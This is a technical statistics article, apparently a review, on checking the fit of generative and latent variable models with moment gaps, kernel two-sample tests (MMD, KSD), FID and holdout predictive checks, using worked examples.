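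The result is much weaker evidence about AIC, because Beaulac counted two parameters per component. By that count, going from three components to 20 adds 34 parameters, so AIC favors the larger mixture only if the log-likelihood rises by more than 34 nats. The correct number is far larger because the data have 33 dimensions. The extra components add 595 parameters if each has a single variance for all the measurements, 1,139 if each has a separate variance for every measurement, and 10,115 if the covariances are unrestricted. With unrestricted covariances, the 20-component mixture would have 11,899 parameters in total, more than the 11,583 numbers in the data set.

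Beaulac does not state which covariances he used. If they were restricted, an AIC with the correct parameter count might well have chosen a small mixture too. Correcting the count might not have been enough if they were unrestricted, because each of the 20 components would have only about 18 observations. That is too few to determine a covariance matrix in 33 dimensions, so only a variance floor would keep the likelihood finite. A fairer test would compare the moment-gap penalty with held-out likelihood, using the same variance floor for every mixture. The experiment does show that three components detect these outliers better than 20.

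### The penalty in a variational autoencoder

The moment gap is more useful for a VAE, because training a VAE does not force its moments to match those of the data. The decoder is trained on values of z from the encoder, but it generates new data from values of z drawn from the prior. If the encoder's values over the whole data set do not follow the prior, the generated data can have the wrong mean and variance even when the reconstructions are excellent. The moment gap uses z from the prior, so it checks the distribution that the model generates.

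Beaulac added the penalty to the ELBO and trained on the MNIST images of the digit four. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better, fell from 94.9 without the penalty to 58.3 with it. For the decoder's mean images, which leave out the pixel noise, the FID was 46.3 without the penalty and 47.6 with it, so he attributes the improvement to better variances.

That explanation fits the numbers, but the penalty is not the only way to get a better score. With the pixel noise left out, the ordinary VAE had a lower distance than the penalised VAE had with noise. Beaulac also chose the training settings by looking for realistic images, and he reports one result for each model. A simpler change, such as learning one shared noise variance, might give the same improvement.

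Beaulac turned to FID because the gap had become a training target, but FID is less independent of the gap than it looks. Ravuri, Rey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods*, point out that FID also compares only first and second moments, though of neural network features instead of pixels. A model could lower both measures and still get the shape of the distribution wrong. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (2023) adds that FID is insensitive to overfitting. An estimate of the held-out likelihood would have helped show whether the penalised VAE was better overall.

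The penalty is also slow to compute. Beaulac's training run needed 500 evaluations of the gap, each with 5,000 draws of z, which took 1,246 seconds on one processor. That is about 2.5 seconds per evaluation, so the time doesn't matter to someone who checks a finished model once. Most of the time goes into averaging 5,000 matrices of 784 × 784 entries, so doubling the number of pixels would roughly quadruple it.

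### Held-out data and standard errors

Beaulac's conclusion mentions using validation data instead of the training set. The EM identity is a strong reason to do so for every model, because a zero gap on the training set may be a consequence of the algorithm. But held-out data have sampling error, so even a perfect model will have a gap. With 1,000 new observations from the mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), the standard error is 0.071 for the mean and 0.134 for the second moment, so a second-moment gap of 0.1 would be no evidence against the model. Reporting each gap with its standard error would show which differences matter.

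The error is harder to calculate on training data, because fitting has already brought the model closer to those data. Psychometricians have a solution from their work with factor models, which are relatives of pPCA that explain test answers by a few hidden traits. They have long judged these models by the differences between observed and fitted means and covariances. Beaulac overlooks this practice in stating that earlier work compared moments only for training.

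Sung, Han and Liu (2024), in *A New Fit Assessment Framework for Common Factor Models Using Generalized Residuals*, extend it to almost any continuous function g of the data. They subtract the average of g under the fitted model from its average in the training data and divide by a standard error. For large samples, n times the variance of the difference is

Var(g) − A I⁻¹ Aᵀ

where A is the covariance between g and the gradient of the log-likelihood for one observation, and I is the Fisher information matrix. The second term allows for having fitted the model to the same data. In a normal model with unknown mean and known variance 1, choosing g(x) = x makes both terms equal to 1. The variance is zero, as it should be, because the fitted mean always equals the sample mean and the difference can't be anything but zero. The formula needs an invertible I, so it is unsuitable for a mixture with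 surplus components or a typical VAE. Held-out data work for those models too, since an ordinary standard error is enough once the parameters are fixed.

A simulation by Sung and colleagues shows how much a check of means and covariances can miss. Twenty measurements depended on two latent traits, which the fitted model assumed were jointly normal. In the misspecified case, the traits came from two equally large groups. Their correlation was −0.25 within each group but +0.2 overall, because the groups had different means. The traits had the same means and covariances as in the correctly specified case, so the usual fit statistics could not detect the misspecification, even though the model's positive correlation had the wrong sign within both groups. The test by Sung and colleagues instead compares the assumed density of the traits at selected points with the average posterior density there.

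### Beyond the first two moments

Beaulac wrote in 2023 that he was extending his metric to higher moments and to any function g(x), so that it could detect skewness or several peaks. The earlier failure with N(0, 5) shows how this could help. Let g(x) be 1 if x lies within one unit of zero and 0 otherwise. Its average is 15.7% under the true mixture and 34.5% under N(0, 5). With 1,000 held-out observations, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the check would easily detect the wrong model. But someone has to think of the right function. Checking skewness would not reveal the error here, because both distributions are symmetric.

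Ravuri and colleagues use such comparisons to find which observations a model neglects. They choose features of the data, then give each held-out observation a weight. The weights start equal and change as little as possible to make the weighted average of the features match the model's average. If a model has dropped a whole group, observations from that group pull the weighted average away from the model's, so their weights fall towards zero. In the hand-worked example, a model that generates only N(2, 1) has a mean of 2, so the procedure would shift weight away from the observations around −2.

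To test the idea, they built artificial models from the CIFAR-10 training images, leaving out zero to eight of the ten classes, and then weighted the test images. The weights identified the missing classes more accurately than two existing measures of coverage, even though the network that supplied the features had not been trained on CIFAR-10. The method depends on those features separating the classes. If a combination of the remaining classes' features can reproduce those of a missing class, the missing class's images may keep their weight, and the model will then appear to cover a class it never generates.

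## Comparing model samples with data by kernel tests

The moment gap and its extensions check only the statistics that an analyst chooses. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares the averages of a large class of functions under the data and the model, and takes the largest difference. It needs only samples from the model, so it works even when nobody can compute p(x).

### From a kernel to a distance

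A kernel is a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two observations are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / (2h²))

which equals 1 when a and b are the same and falls towards zero as they move apart. The bandwidth h determines how quickly it falls. For observations with several measurements, the squared Euclidean distance replaces (a − b)².

Let x and x′ be independent draws from the true distribution, and y and y′ independent draws from the model. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the formula

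MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

If the model and data distributions are the same, the average kernel similarity is equal for pairs of model samples, pairs of data points, and mixed pairs, so the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero. If the distributions differ, pairs from the same distribution are on average more similar than mixed pairs. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

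The function that the search finds is, up to a scale factor,

f(t) = E[k(x, t)] − E[k(y, t)]

The witness function shows where the model is wrong. It is positive where the model produces too few observations and negative where the model produces too many.

Take the equal mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1) as the truth and N(0, 5) as the model. Their moment gap is zero, but with h = 1 their MMD² is 0.042. The kernel matters, however. With k(a, b) = (1 + ab)², the formula becomes

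MMD² = 2 (difference in means)² + (difference in second moments)²

which is just another moment gap, and it is zero for these two distributions.

### Testing the difference by shuffling

To estimate MMD² from two samples, replace each expectation with an average over pairs, without pairing any observation with itself. Suppose the held-out observations are 0, 1 and 2, the model has generated 3, 4 and 5, and h = 1. The kernel is 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2, 0.011 at distance 3 and practically zero beyond that. The three pairs within either sample average 0.449, and the nine pairs across the samples average 0.101. The estimate is

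0.449 + 0.449 − 2 × 0.101 = 0.696

A permutation test shows whether this is more than chance would produce. If the model were right, the labels "real" and "generated" would be arbitrary, so any other way of assigning them would be equally likely. The test has three steps:

1. Pool the six points.
2. Split them into two groups of three in every possible way and recompute the estimate each time.
3. Take as the p-value the share of splits whose estimate is at least as large as the original.

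There are 20 splits, and every value occurs twice because swapping the two groups doesn't change the estimate. The original split gives the largest value, 0.696, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, which is the lowest this test can give with three points per sample. The next largest value is 0.284, and the lowest is −0.501, when the groups are 0, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 5. The estimate can be negative because it is unbiased for a quantity that may be zero. With larger samples there are too many splits to list, so people use a random selection of perhaps 1,000.

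### Why the real sample must be held out

Comparing model samples with the training data breaks the assumption that the labels are arbitrary, because fitting has already pulled the model towards those data. In the extreme case, a model memorises the training observations 0, 1 and 2 and generates exactly those, which gives an estimate of −0.367 against the training set. This is a better score than that of a perfect model drawing fresh observations, which would average zero.

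Held-out data remove this advantage but may not reveal the copying. Suppose a model stores 1,000 draws from the mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1) and generates samples by picking from them at random. Its expected MMD² on held-out data is 0.0007. With 1,000 points in each sample, the estimate has a random error of about 0.001, so the test would usually miss the copying.

Lloyd and Ghahramani, in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, defend reusing the training data to check whether a model can mimic it. They generated ten-dimensional data from four normal clusters and one heavy-tailed cluster, fitted five normal components, and compared samples from the fitted model with the data along the first two principal components. The p-value was 0.05, and the witness function clearly picked out the heavy-tailed cluster. With ten components, the difference was no longer significant.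 Fitting tends to hide faults rather than create them, so a fault found this way is worth taking seriously, but passing the test is weak evidence that the model will match future data.

### Choosing the kernel

In theory, a Gaussian kernel detects every difference, but with a finite sample the bandwidth can determine whether the test works, because a very wide kernel mostly compares means. In the comparison with N(0, 5), increasing the bandwidth h from 1 to 10 reduces MMD² from 0.042 to 0.0000015. With 1,000 points in each sample, the random error falls only from 0.001 to 0.00014, so MMD² goes from about 40 times the random error to about a hundredth of it.

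Many people set the bandwidth h to the median distance between observations. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Sutherland, Tung and colleagues, 2016) tested this rule on two distributions, each a grid of 25 small clusters, that differed only in the shape of each cluster. The rule always gave too large a bandwidth because the median distance reflects the spacing of the grid.

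"Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy" proposes choosing the kernel that maximises the test's estimated power, meaning its probability of detecting a real difference. The kernel must be chosen using separate data, or the p-value is invalid. The researchers tried this on a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on MNIST digits, whose images people had told apart from real ones only 52.4% of the time. They converted all pixels to black or white, learned a kernel with a separate weight for each pixel, and ran the test on 100 fresh samples. The p-value was 0.001 or less every time. A Gaussian kernel with a single optimised bandwidth rejected the model at the 1% level in 57% of the tests, and one with the median bandwidth did so in 42%. According to the witness function, the GAN produced slightly too many slanted strokes and too few upright 1s, which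 would be hard to see in the samples.

Tests with smooth kernels also tend to miss rare observations. Lloyd and Ghahramani fitted a normal distribution to 64 of Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, deliberately leaving out two outliers. The test on all 66 gave a p-value of about 0.5, although the model did not account for the outliers. Lloyd and Ghahramani don't regard this as a failure, since a test sensitive to every kind of discrepancy would have little power against any of them.

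Power also falls as the number of measurements per point grows. Suppose the measurements are independent with variance 1, and the model is right except that one mean is off by half a standard deviation. With 200 points in each sample and the median bandwidth, MMD² is more than five times its random error for ten measurements, but only about half its random error for 1,000, because the other 999 measurements add only noise. Reducing the data to a few features first can help, but the test then misses any fault that those features don't reflect.

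### Replacing the model's samples with a gradient

Generating samples throws away what the model's formula tells us about its density. The kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) uses the gradient of log p(x) instead, and compares it with the real data directly. In one dimension, write g(x) for the derivative of log p(x). For any smooth function f that does not grow too fast,

E[g(x) f(x) + f′(x)] = 0

when x comes from the model. The reason is that p(x) times the expression in brackets is the derivative of p(x) f(x), which integrates to zero.

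If real data give an average other than zero, the model is wrong. For a standard normal model, g(x) = −x. Choosing f(x) = x turns the average into 1 − E[x²], so data with a second moment of 1.5 give −0.5. The KSD is the largest such average over a class of functions defined by a kernel. Its square is the average over pairs of real observations of

g(x) g(x′) k(x, x′) + g(x) ∂k/∂x′ + g(x′) ∂k/∂x + ∂²k/∂x∂x′

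The method depends on the model only through g. Multiplying p by a constant leaves g unchanged, so the method also works for models whose normalising constant is unknown.

This has a drawback for mixtures, because the gradient contains little information about how much probability each group has. For example, if two mixtures both have components N(−5, 1) and N(5, 1), but one has equal weights and the other has weights 0.7 and 0.3, their gradients differ noticeably only within about one unit of zero, where about three observations in 100,000 fall. The KSD would hardly distinguish the two mixtures, but a comparison of means would do so easily.

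### Averaging the gradient over the latent variable

For most latent variable models nobody can compute log p(x), so its gradient seems out of reach too. Kanagawa, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Stein Test for Comparing Latent Variable Models*, get around this with a short identity. Differentiating p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz and dividing by p(x) gives

∇ log p(x) = ∫ ∇ log p(x|z) · [p(x|z) p(z) / p(x)] dz

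The bracket is the posterior of z given x, so the gradient we need is the posterior average of ∇ log p(x|z). Usually, ∇ log p(x|z) is easy to compute. With a Gaussian decoder, for example, it is the decoder's mean minus x, divided by the variance.

The identity is easy to check on an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(4, 1). At x = 2, each component has posterior probability one half, and the two conditional gradients are −2 and 2. Their average is zero, which matches the gradient of the mixture's log density at its local minimum between the two peaks.

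For each observation, Kanagawa and colleagues draw z from its posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo and average the gradients over the draws. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the chain samples the posterior. If a chain at x = 2 never left the first component, it would give a gradient of −2 instead of zero, and a correct model would appear wrong. Too few draws make the gradient noisy and the test less sensitive.

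### Testing which of two models is closer

Both discrepancies can test whether a model is exactly right, but we already know that a complicated model is not. With h = 1 in the earlier mixture example, the random error of MMD² under a correct model is about 1/n, where n is the number of points in each sample. A model with a true MMD² of 0.0001 would usually pass with 1,000 points and very probably fail with 100,000. The p-value therefore depends on the sample size as much as on the quality of the model. *Informative Features for Model Comparison* (Jitkrittum, Sangkloy and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which a version of the MMD test rejected every GAN that the researchers tried.

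A relative test compares two models to determine which is closer to the data, though even the closer one may be a poor model. It estimates each model's discrepancy from the data, subtracts the second from the first, and divides the difference by its standard error. If the result exceeds 1.645, the second model is significantly closer at the 5% level. More data makes this ranking more reliable, whereas with enough data a test of exact fit would reject both models if neither is perfect.

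Kanagawa and colleagues compared their relative KSD test with a relative MMD test in three simulations. One used latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model, with three topics, a vocabulary of 100 words and 50 words per document. In the true model, most documents were mainly about one topic. Both candidate models mixed the topics too evenly, one slightly more than the other. The table shows how often each test identified the better candidate at the 5% level, over 300 trials.

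| Documents | Relative MMD test | Relative KSD test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.7% | 16.3% |
| 200 | 16.0% | 54.0% |
| 300 | 31.0% | 69.0% |

When the first candidate was the better one, the KSD test wrongly preferred the second in at most 0.7% of trials and the MMD test in at most 4.7%. Another simulation compared versions of probabilistic principal component analysis that had 50 measurements and ten latent dimensions and differed in a single entry of the matrix W. The KSD test soon detected the difference almost every time, while the MMD test detected it much less often. The exact gradient is available for these models, and using it instead of posterior samples did not visibly change the results.

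These results are good evidence that the gradient provides useful information that would take many samples to obtain otherwise. However, all the data were simulated, and none of the models was a variational autoencoder, for which posterior sampling can be much harder. Even the topic model needed 5,000 preliminary sampling steps for each document. The test can also produce too many false positives when the two models are nearly identical, because its normal approximation can fail.

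Jitkrittum and colleagues designed relative tests that also show where one model is better. Their sample-based version computes the witness function of each model at a few chosen observations, w₁ to w_J, and averages the squares:

(1/J) [f(w₁)² + … + f(w_J)²]

The model with the smaller average is closer to the data around those observations. Users can choose observations that represent something they care about, such as smiling faces, or let an algorithm use data kept out of the test to find the observations that best separate the models.

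In one study, a kernel test compared a GAN after 15 passes through the MNIST training images with the same GAN after 17. The two extra passes had improved its 6s but made its 3s and 9s worse, which a single overall score would have hidden. Different sets of observations can favour different models, each with statistical significance, so a report of the result should say which set was used.

### What happens when MMD becomes the target

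Since MMD needs no likelihood, it can also be used to train a model, but the trained model may fit only part of the data. Theis and colleagues show this by fitting a single normal distribution, with equal variance in every direction, to data from a mixture. Maximum likelihood gave a broad distribution that covered all the data and much of the empty space between the groups. Minimising either MMD or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, gave a narrow distribution that fitted one group well and missed the rest.

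A one-dimensional example shows the size of the trade-off. In this example, 70% of the data come from N(−4, 1), 30% come from N(4, 1), and the kernel is Gaussian with h = 1.

| Fitted by | Mean | Variance | MMD² | Log-likelihood per observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −1.6 | 14.4 | 0.171 | −2.75 |
| Minimum MMD | −4.0 | 2.1 | 0.082 | −6.10 |

The second model has half the MMD² of the first, yet it almost never generates samples resembling 30% of the data. Held-out data would not help, because these figures describe the distributions themselves and involve no overfitting. The ranking depends on the kernel. With h = 10, the broad distribution would have the lower MMD², because a wide kernel mainly compares means and variances.

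None of this makes MMD worse than likelihood in general. If the family of models contains the true distribution, both criteria recover it given enough data. If it doesn't, the two criteria lead to different kinds of error, so a model needs checking for the errors that its training criterion penalizes only weakly.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

For images, a popular alternative to MMD is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the means μ and covariances Σ of features from a network trained to classify photographs: FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½). In *What FID Hides* (2026), researchers adjusted the pixels of 512 noise images until the means and covariances of their features resembled those of real photographs. The images remained unrecognisable but reached an FID of 24.7, while a second set of real photographs scored 58.6. An MMD-type distance on the same features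 also failed to detect the noise images. The small sample is partly to blame, since estimating the covariance of 2,048 features takes at least about that many images, as *MIND* (2026) points out. Choosing the model with the lower FID also produces a winner when both are equally good. When Jitkrittum and colleagues compared two equally good sources of images, this rule called the first one worse 53% of the time in one set-up and 70% in another. FID also depends on the reference images, and *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports consistently better FIDs against the training set than against the test set. Despite these problems, *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) describes FID as arguably the most widely used metric. It has also become a training target, and *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) rewards a model for each image that lowers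 it. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), the best generators now have lower FIDs than real validation images, although their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. The paper proposes averaging the distance over six networks, which makes it harder to exploit the blind spots of any one of them, but the new score still compares only means and covariances.

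## Running predictive checks on held-out data and in latent space

A predictive check tests whether the fitted model reproduces one feature of the data that matters to the user, such as the largest claim in a year of insurance claims, whereas kernel distances and the FID summarise the difference between two whole samples. The user chooses a statistic d that turns a data set into a number, simulates many data sets of the same size from the fitted model, and compares d for the real data with its values for the simulated data sets. If only 3 of 1,000 simulated data sets have a largest claim at least as big as the real one, the p-value is 0.003, and the model probably makes large claims too rare.

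The parameters θ of a fitted model are uncertain, so Bayesians draw a new θ before simulating each data set. George Box proposed in 1980 to draw θ from its prior. Irwin Guttman in 1967 and Donald Rubin in 1984 proposed drawing it from its posterior given the data, which gives the posterior predictive check. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, extended the check to statistics that depend on θ as well as the data, such as the sum of squared standardised residuals. Gelman recalls in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014) that several journals rejected the paper before *Statistica Sinica* published it.

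### A check that a bad model cannot fail

Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2024), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, show what can go wrong with a very simple model. The model is a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known variance σ², and the statistic is the sample mean ȳ. With a flat prior, the posterior of μ is N(ȳ, σ²/n). The mean of a simulated data set varies around μ with variance σ²/n, so altogether the simulated means follow

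N(ȳ, 2σ²/n)

This distribution is centred exactly on the real value. Half of the simulated means exceed it, and the p-value is 0.5.

An informative prior pulls the centre away from ȳ, but the p-value still tends to 0.5 because the pull shrinks like 1/n and the spread only like 1/√n. For example, with σ = 1, a N(0, 1) prior and ȳ = 1, the p-value is 0.472 for 100 observations and 0.497 for 10,000.

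This calculation does not require the data to be normal. If they come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean and the average of a million draws varies as much as a single draw, a normal model is badly wrong, but the p-value still tends to 0.5.

Statisticians call this fault the double use of data. We used the sample mean both to fit the model and to check it, much as people use the training likelihood both to fit a model and to evaluate it. How much harm this does depends on the statistic. The distribution of the sample variance does not depend on μ in this model, so fitting μ brings the simulated variances no closer to the real one. With that statistic, the ordinary check works properly and would easily detect Cauchy data. For most latent variable models, however, it is hard to work out how strongly a statistic's distribution depends on the fitted parameters.

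The p-value of 0.5 is defensible because a normal model with a free mean does reproduce the mean of its data, but we knew that before running the check.

### Why recalibration does not add power

A p-value is calibrated if it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when the model is right, so that a correct model fails a test at the 5% level 5% of the time. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) calibrates posterior predictive p-values with a second round of simulation. The method repeatedly draws θ from the prior, simulates a data set and runs the check on it. The calibrated p-value is the fraction of these simulated p-values that are at or below the p-value from the real data. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura had earlier proposed a version that draws θ from the posterior.

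Recalibration is useful when misfit moves the original p-value in the right direction but not far enough. If correct models nearly always give p-values between 0.4 and 0.6, then a value of 0.3 is strong evidence against a model, and recalibration turns it into a more extreme p-value. Recalibration cannot help when good and bad models give the same p-values, because their recalibrated p-values will also be the same.

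In the example with the sample mean, the only variation left is simulation noise. With 1,000 simulated data sets, the estimated p-value varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.016, and recalibration only ranks this noise. The recalibrated p-value is therefore uniform whether the data are normal or Cauchy.

### The holdout predictive check

Moran and colleagues instead fit the model to one part of the data and compute the statistic on another:

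1. Split the data at random into y_obs and y_new.
2. Compute the posterior of θ from y_obs alone.
3. Draw θ from this posterior and simulate a data set of the same size as y_new.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of simulated data sets whose statistic is larger than that of y_new.

In the earlier normal model, with σ = 1, a flat prior and 100 observations in each part, the simulated means follow a normal distribution centred on the mean of y_obs with variance 0.02. If the data are normal with variance 1, the difference between the means of y_new and y_obs also has variance 0.02, so the p-value is uniform. If the data are Cauchy with scale 1, the difference is Cauchy with scale 2, so the mean of y_new is usually far from the simulated means. The table shows how often a two-sided test at the 5% level would reject the normal model.

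| Check of the sample mean | Normal data | Cauchy data |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | 0% | 0% |
| Recalibrated posterior predictive | 5% | 5% |
| Holdout, 100 observations in each part | 5% | 91% |

Moran and colleagues proved that the holdout p-value becomes uniform in large samples when the model is correct. The proof requires the statistic to be approximately normal in large samples, with a mean that changes smoothly with θ. It also requires the posterior to approach a normal distribution close to the true θ, with covariance equal to the inverse of the Fisher information matrix divided by n. A mixture with an extra component violates the second condition because its Fisher information matrix has no inverse.

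The theorem also assumes that θ is drawn from a posterior, but people who fit a mixture or a variational autoencoder (VAE) usually have a single estimate. In the normal example, simulating from that estimate halves the variance of the simulated means to 0.01, so a correct model fails the 5% test about 17% of the time. Using ten times as many observations for fitting as for checking reduces this to 6%. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, 2026) gives a similar condition for a related check, which is calibrated if the held-out set becomes negligibly small compared with the training set.

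Moran and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the data can reduce power, makes the p-value depend on the particular split, and rules out statistics that need all the observations together. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) adds that splitting leaves far less data for estimating the posterior, which may make a misspecified model harder to detect. When a statistic is independent of the fitted parameters, like the sample variance above, it is better to use all the data.

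### Regression, news articles and factor analysis

Moran and colleagues' first experiment used a ridge regression with 50 observations and 100 predictors, which can easily overfit. The prior variance of the coefficients, c, controls how much it overfits, because a small c pulls the coefficients towards zero and a large c leaves them almost free. The statistic was the average squared standardised residual. Over 100 simulated data sets, the posterior predictive p-values stayed close to 0.5 at every value of c. The two recalibrated versions varied more but did not reject the overfitted models either. The holdout p-values were, as desired, roughly uniform when c was small and concentrated near zero when c was large.

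In the second experiment, they fitted latent Dirichlet allocation to 100,000 *New York Times* articles with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. They checked it on 1,000 other articles, using the log-likelihood of the words as the statistic. Each article has its own latent mix of topics, so they split each article's words in half, inferring the mix from one half and checking the model on the other. The ordinary check used the same words for both steps. Its p-value stayed near 0.5 up to 1,000 topics, while the holdout check began to reject the model beyond 200.

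Moran and colleagues say that with 1,000 topics the model gives each word a separate topic and memorises the data. This cannot literally be true, as there are 5,000 words, but the score on the unseen halves of the articles does show that the model overfitted. The holdout check did not reject models with very few topics, although these are presumably too simple. Moran and colleagues suggest that a model with too few components spreads its probability widely to cover the data, and that its simulated data sets then vary too much for the real one to stand out.

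The third experiment used probabilistic principal component analysis (pPCA), a linear model. The data had six measurements generated from two latent variables, but two of the measurements depended on the latent variables nonlinearly, through a square and a sine. The ordinary check rejected pPCA in 12.6% of the trials, and the holdout check rejected it in 63.2%.

The holdout check is clearly more sensitive here, but some of the 63.2% may be false alarms. Moran and colleagues fitted pPCA by maximum likelihood, which their theorem does not cover, and they report that the holdout p-values were not perfectly calibrated when the data were linear.

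### What a single split can miss

Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, independently proposed the same procedure and called it the single split predictive check. They found that an earlier version of Moran and colleagues' check, which averaged over possible new data sets, was not calibrated.

Their main addition is a theorem about the check's power. If the best-fitting model gets the expected value of the statistic wrong, the check will reject it with near certainty given enough data. If the model gets the expected value right, the power may level off below one no matter how much data there is.

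For example, suppose we use the sample mean to test a normal model that assumes the wrong standard deviation. If the true value is twice the assumed one, a 5% test rejects the model only 33% of the time, whatever the sample size. If the true value is half the assumed one, the test rejects about once in 10,000 trials. The Cauchy example makes the holdout check look more powerful than it usually is, because the spread of a Cauchy mean does not shrink as the sample grows.

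Li and Huggins saw the same limit in a simulation. They fitted a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, to counts with a mean of 2 and a variance of 402. With the sample mean as the statistic, the single split check rejected the model about 90% of the time, and more data did not help. With the second moment, the power approached one. A better statistic therefore solves the problem, but choosing it requires already suspecting that the variance is wrong.

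Their second method, the divided split predictive check, depends less on the choice. It divides the data into k parts and runs a holdout check in each. It then tests whether the k p-values are uniform, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This also detects p-values that cluster too much around 0.5, as they do when the model's variance is too large. Li and Huggins proved that the check's power tends to one whenever the p-values from the parts are not uniform.

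The method needs a lot of data. The recommended number of parts, k, is just below the square root of the sample size, so 5,000 observations give 64 parts of about 78 each. In the Poisson simulation, fitting on 10% or 90% of each part still produced too many false alarms, and fitting on half worked best.

With grouped data, the split also determines which part of the model the check tests. If the data are exam results for pupils in different schools, holding out some pupils from each school tests the distribution of results given the school's latent variable, while holding out whole schools tests the distribution of that latent variable.

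### Comparing inferred latent variables with the prior

One can check the latent variables more directly. Seth, Murray and Williams (2017), in *Model Criticism in Latent Space*, start from the fact that a model gives the same joint distribution over (x, z) whether one draws z from the prior and then x given z, or draws x from p(x) and then z from its posterior given x. So if an observation x came from the model, one draw from the posterior of z given x is a draw from the prior.

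A single draw is hardly enough to test against a distribution, so the check takes one posterior draw of z for each observation in the data set, pools the draws, and compares them with the prior. The distribution of the pooled draws is called the aggregated posterior. Taking many draws for the same observation would not work, because they would only follow that observation's own posterior.

Suppose the data come from an equal mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), and we fit the one-dimensional model x = 2z + noise, with a standard normal z and noise of variance 1. Under the model, x ~ N(0, 5), which has the same mean and variance as the data. The posterior of z given x is N(0.4x, 0.2). Pooling one posterior draw per observation gives an equal mixture of N(−0.8, 0.36) and N(0.8, 0.36), which has mean 0 and variance 1, like the prior. But it has two peaks, and its density at zero is 0.27, compared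 with 0.40 for the prior.

The check therefore detects the two groups, but a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs roughly four to five times as many observations in latent space as it does on x, because the largest gap between the cumulative distributions is 0.046 for z and 0.099 for x. The advantage of checking z is that the result shows which assumption to change.

Seth and colleagues used it this way on 50,000 small patches of greyscale photographs, with a factor model that had 16 latent variables per patch. Under a normal prior, the pooled draws were too concentrated around zero. The spread of one latent variable also depended on the value of another, so they were not independent. Both problems remained under a Laplace prior. The third prior gave all 16 latent variables in a patch the same variance, drawn from eight possible values, so that they tended to be large or small together. This prior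 matched the pooled draws well, and the pixel values of simulated patches also came closer to the real ones. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test still rejected it, but with 800,000 pooled draws even a slight mismatch would be significant.

Seth and colleagues also applied the method to monthly measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, modelled as a random smooth curve. The first model had a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the latent values that fitted worst corresponded to an upward trend and a yearly cycle. Adding a cycle raised the p-value to 0.08, and adding a long-term trend raised it to 0.55. The second model would have passed a 5% test even though it did not properly account for the trend. They noticed this problem only by looking at the individual latent values.

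They say that their method avoids the double use of data. This holds if the prior on the parameters is chosen in advance and the check draws the parameters and z together from the posterior. In the carbon dioxide example, however, they centred the priors on maximum likelihood estimates from the same measurements. For a model fitted by maximum likelihood, pooling the latent variables of held-out observations is safer.

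The check also cannot detect a bad fit after posterior collapse, because the pooled draws then always match the prior perfectly. For example, the model x = 0·z + noise with variance 5 passes, but the model above fails, even though both give x the same distribution.

### Generating from the pooled latent variables

A mismatch with the prior matters less if new data are not generated from the prior. Many recent systems, including latent diffusion models, first train an encoder and decoder and then fit a second model to the encoded data. To generate new data, they draw z from the second model. Dutta and Moran's aggregated posterior predictive check tests this kind of generation. It divides the data into three parts, fits the model to the first part, pools the latent variables inferred from the second, generates new data from the pool, and compares the new data with the third part.

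In a pPCA simulation, the true latent variables formed two clusters, so the normal prior was wrong. Over 500 trials, data generated from the prior almost always failed a check of the overall mean, while data generated from the pool gave approximately uniform p-values.

The prior failed this check partly because the model assumed that every measurement had mean zero, and Dutta and Moran did not subtract the actual mean before fitting. If they had, the prior would have passed, but it would still have missed the clusters.

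Their theory is more informative about when to generate from the pool, which works well if the data determine the latent variables precisely. In the one-dimensional example above, they do not. The noise blurs the two groups once when z is inferred and again when x is generated, so generating from the pool lowers the density at x = 0 only from 0.178 to 0.151, while the true density is 0.054.

### Three questions about a VAE

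Barkhof and Aziz combine checks on the data and on the latent variables into three questions about a VAE:

- Do data generated from the prior resemble real data?
- Does z contain information that is useful to the person who wants the model?
- Do the encoder and the decoder describe the same joint distribution of x and z?

The statistic in these checks is the log-probability that a simple second model, chosen to capture one aspect of the data, gives to an observation. For handwritten digits, the second model was a mixture with one component per digit. For sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, one model captured sentence length and another captured topics.

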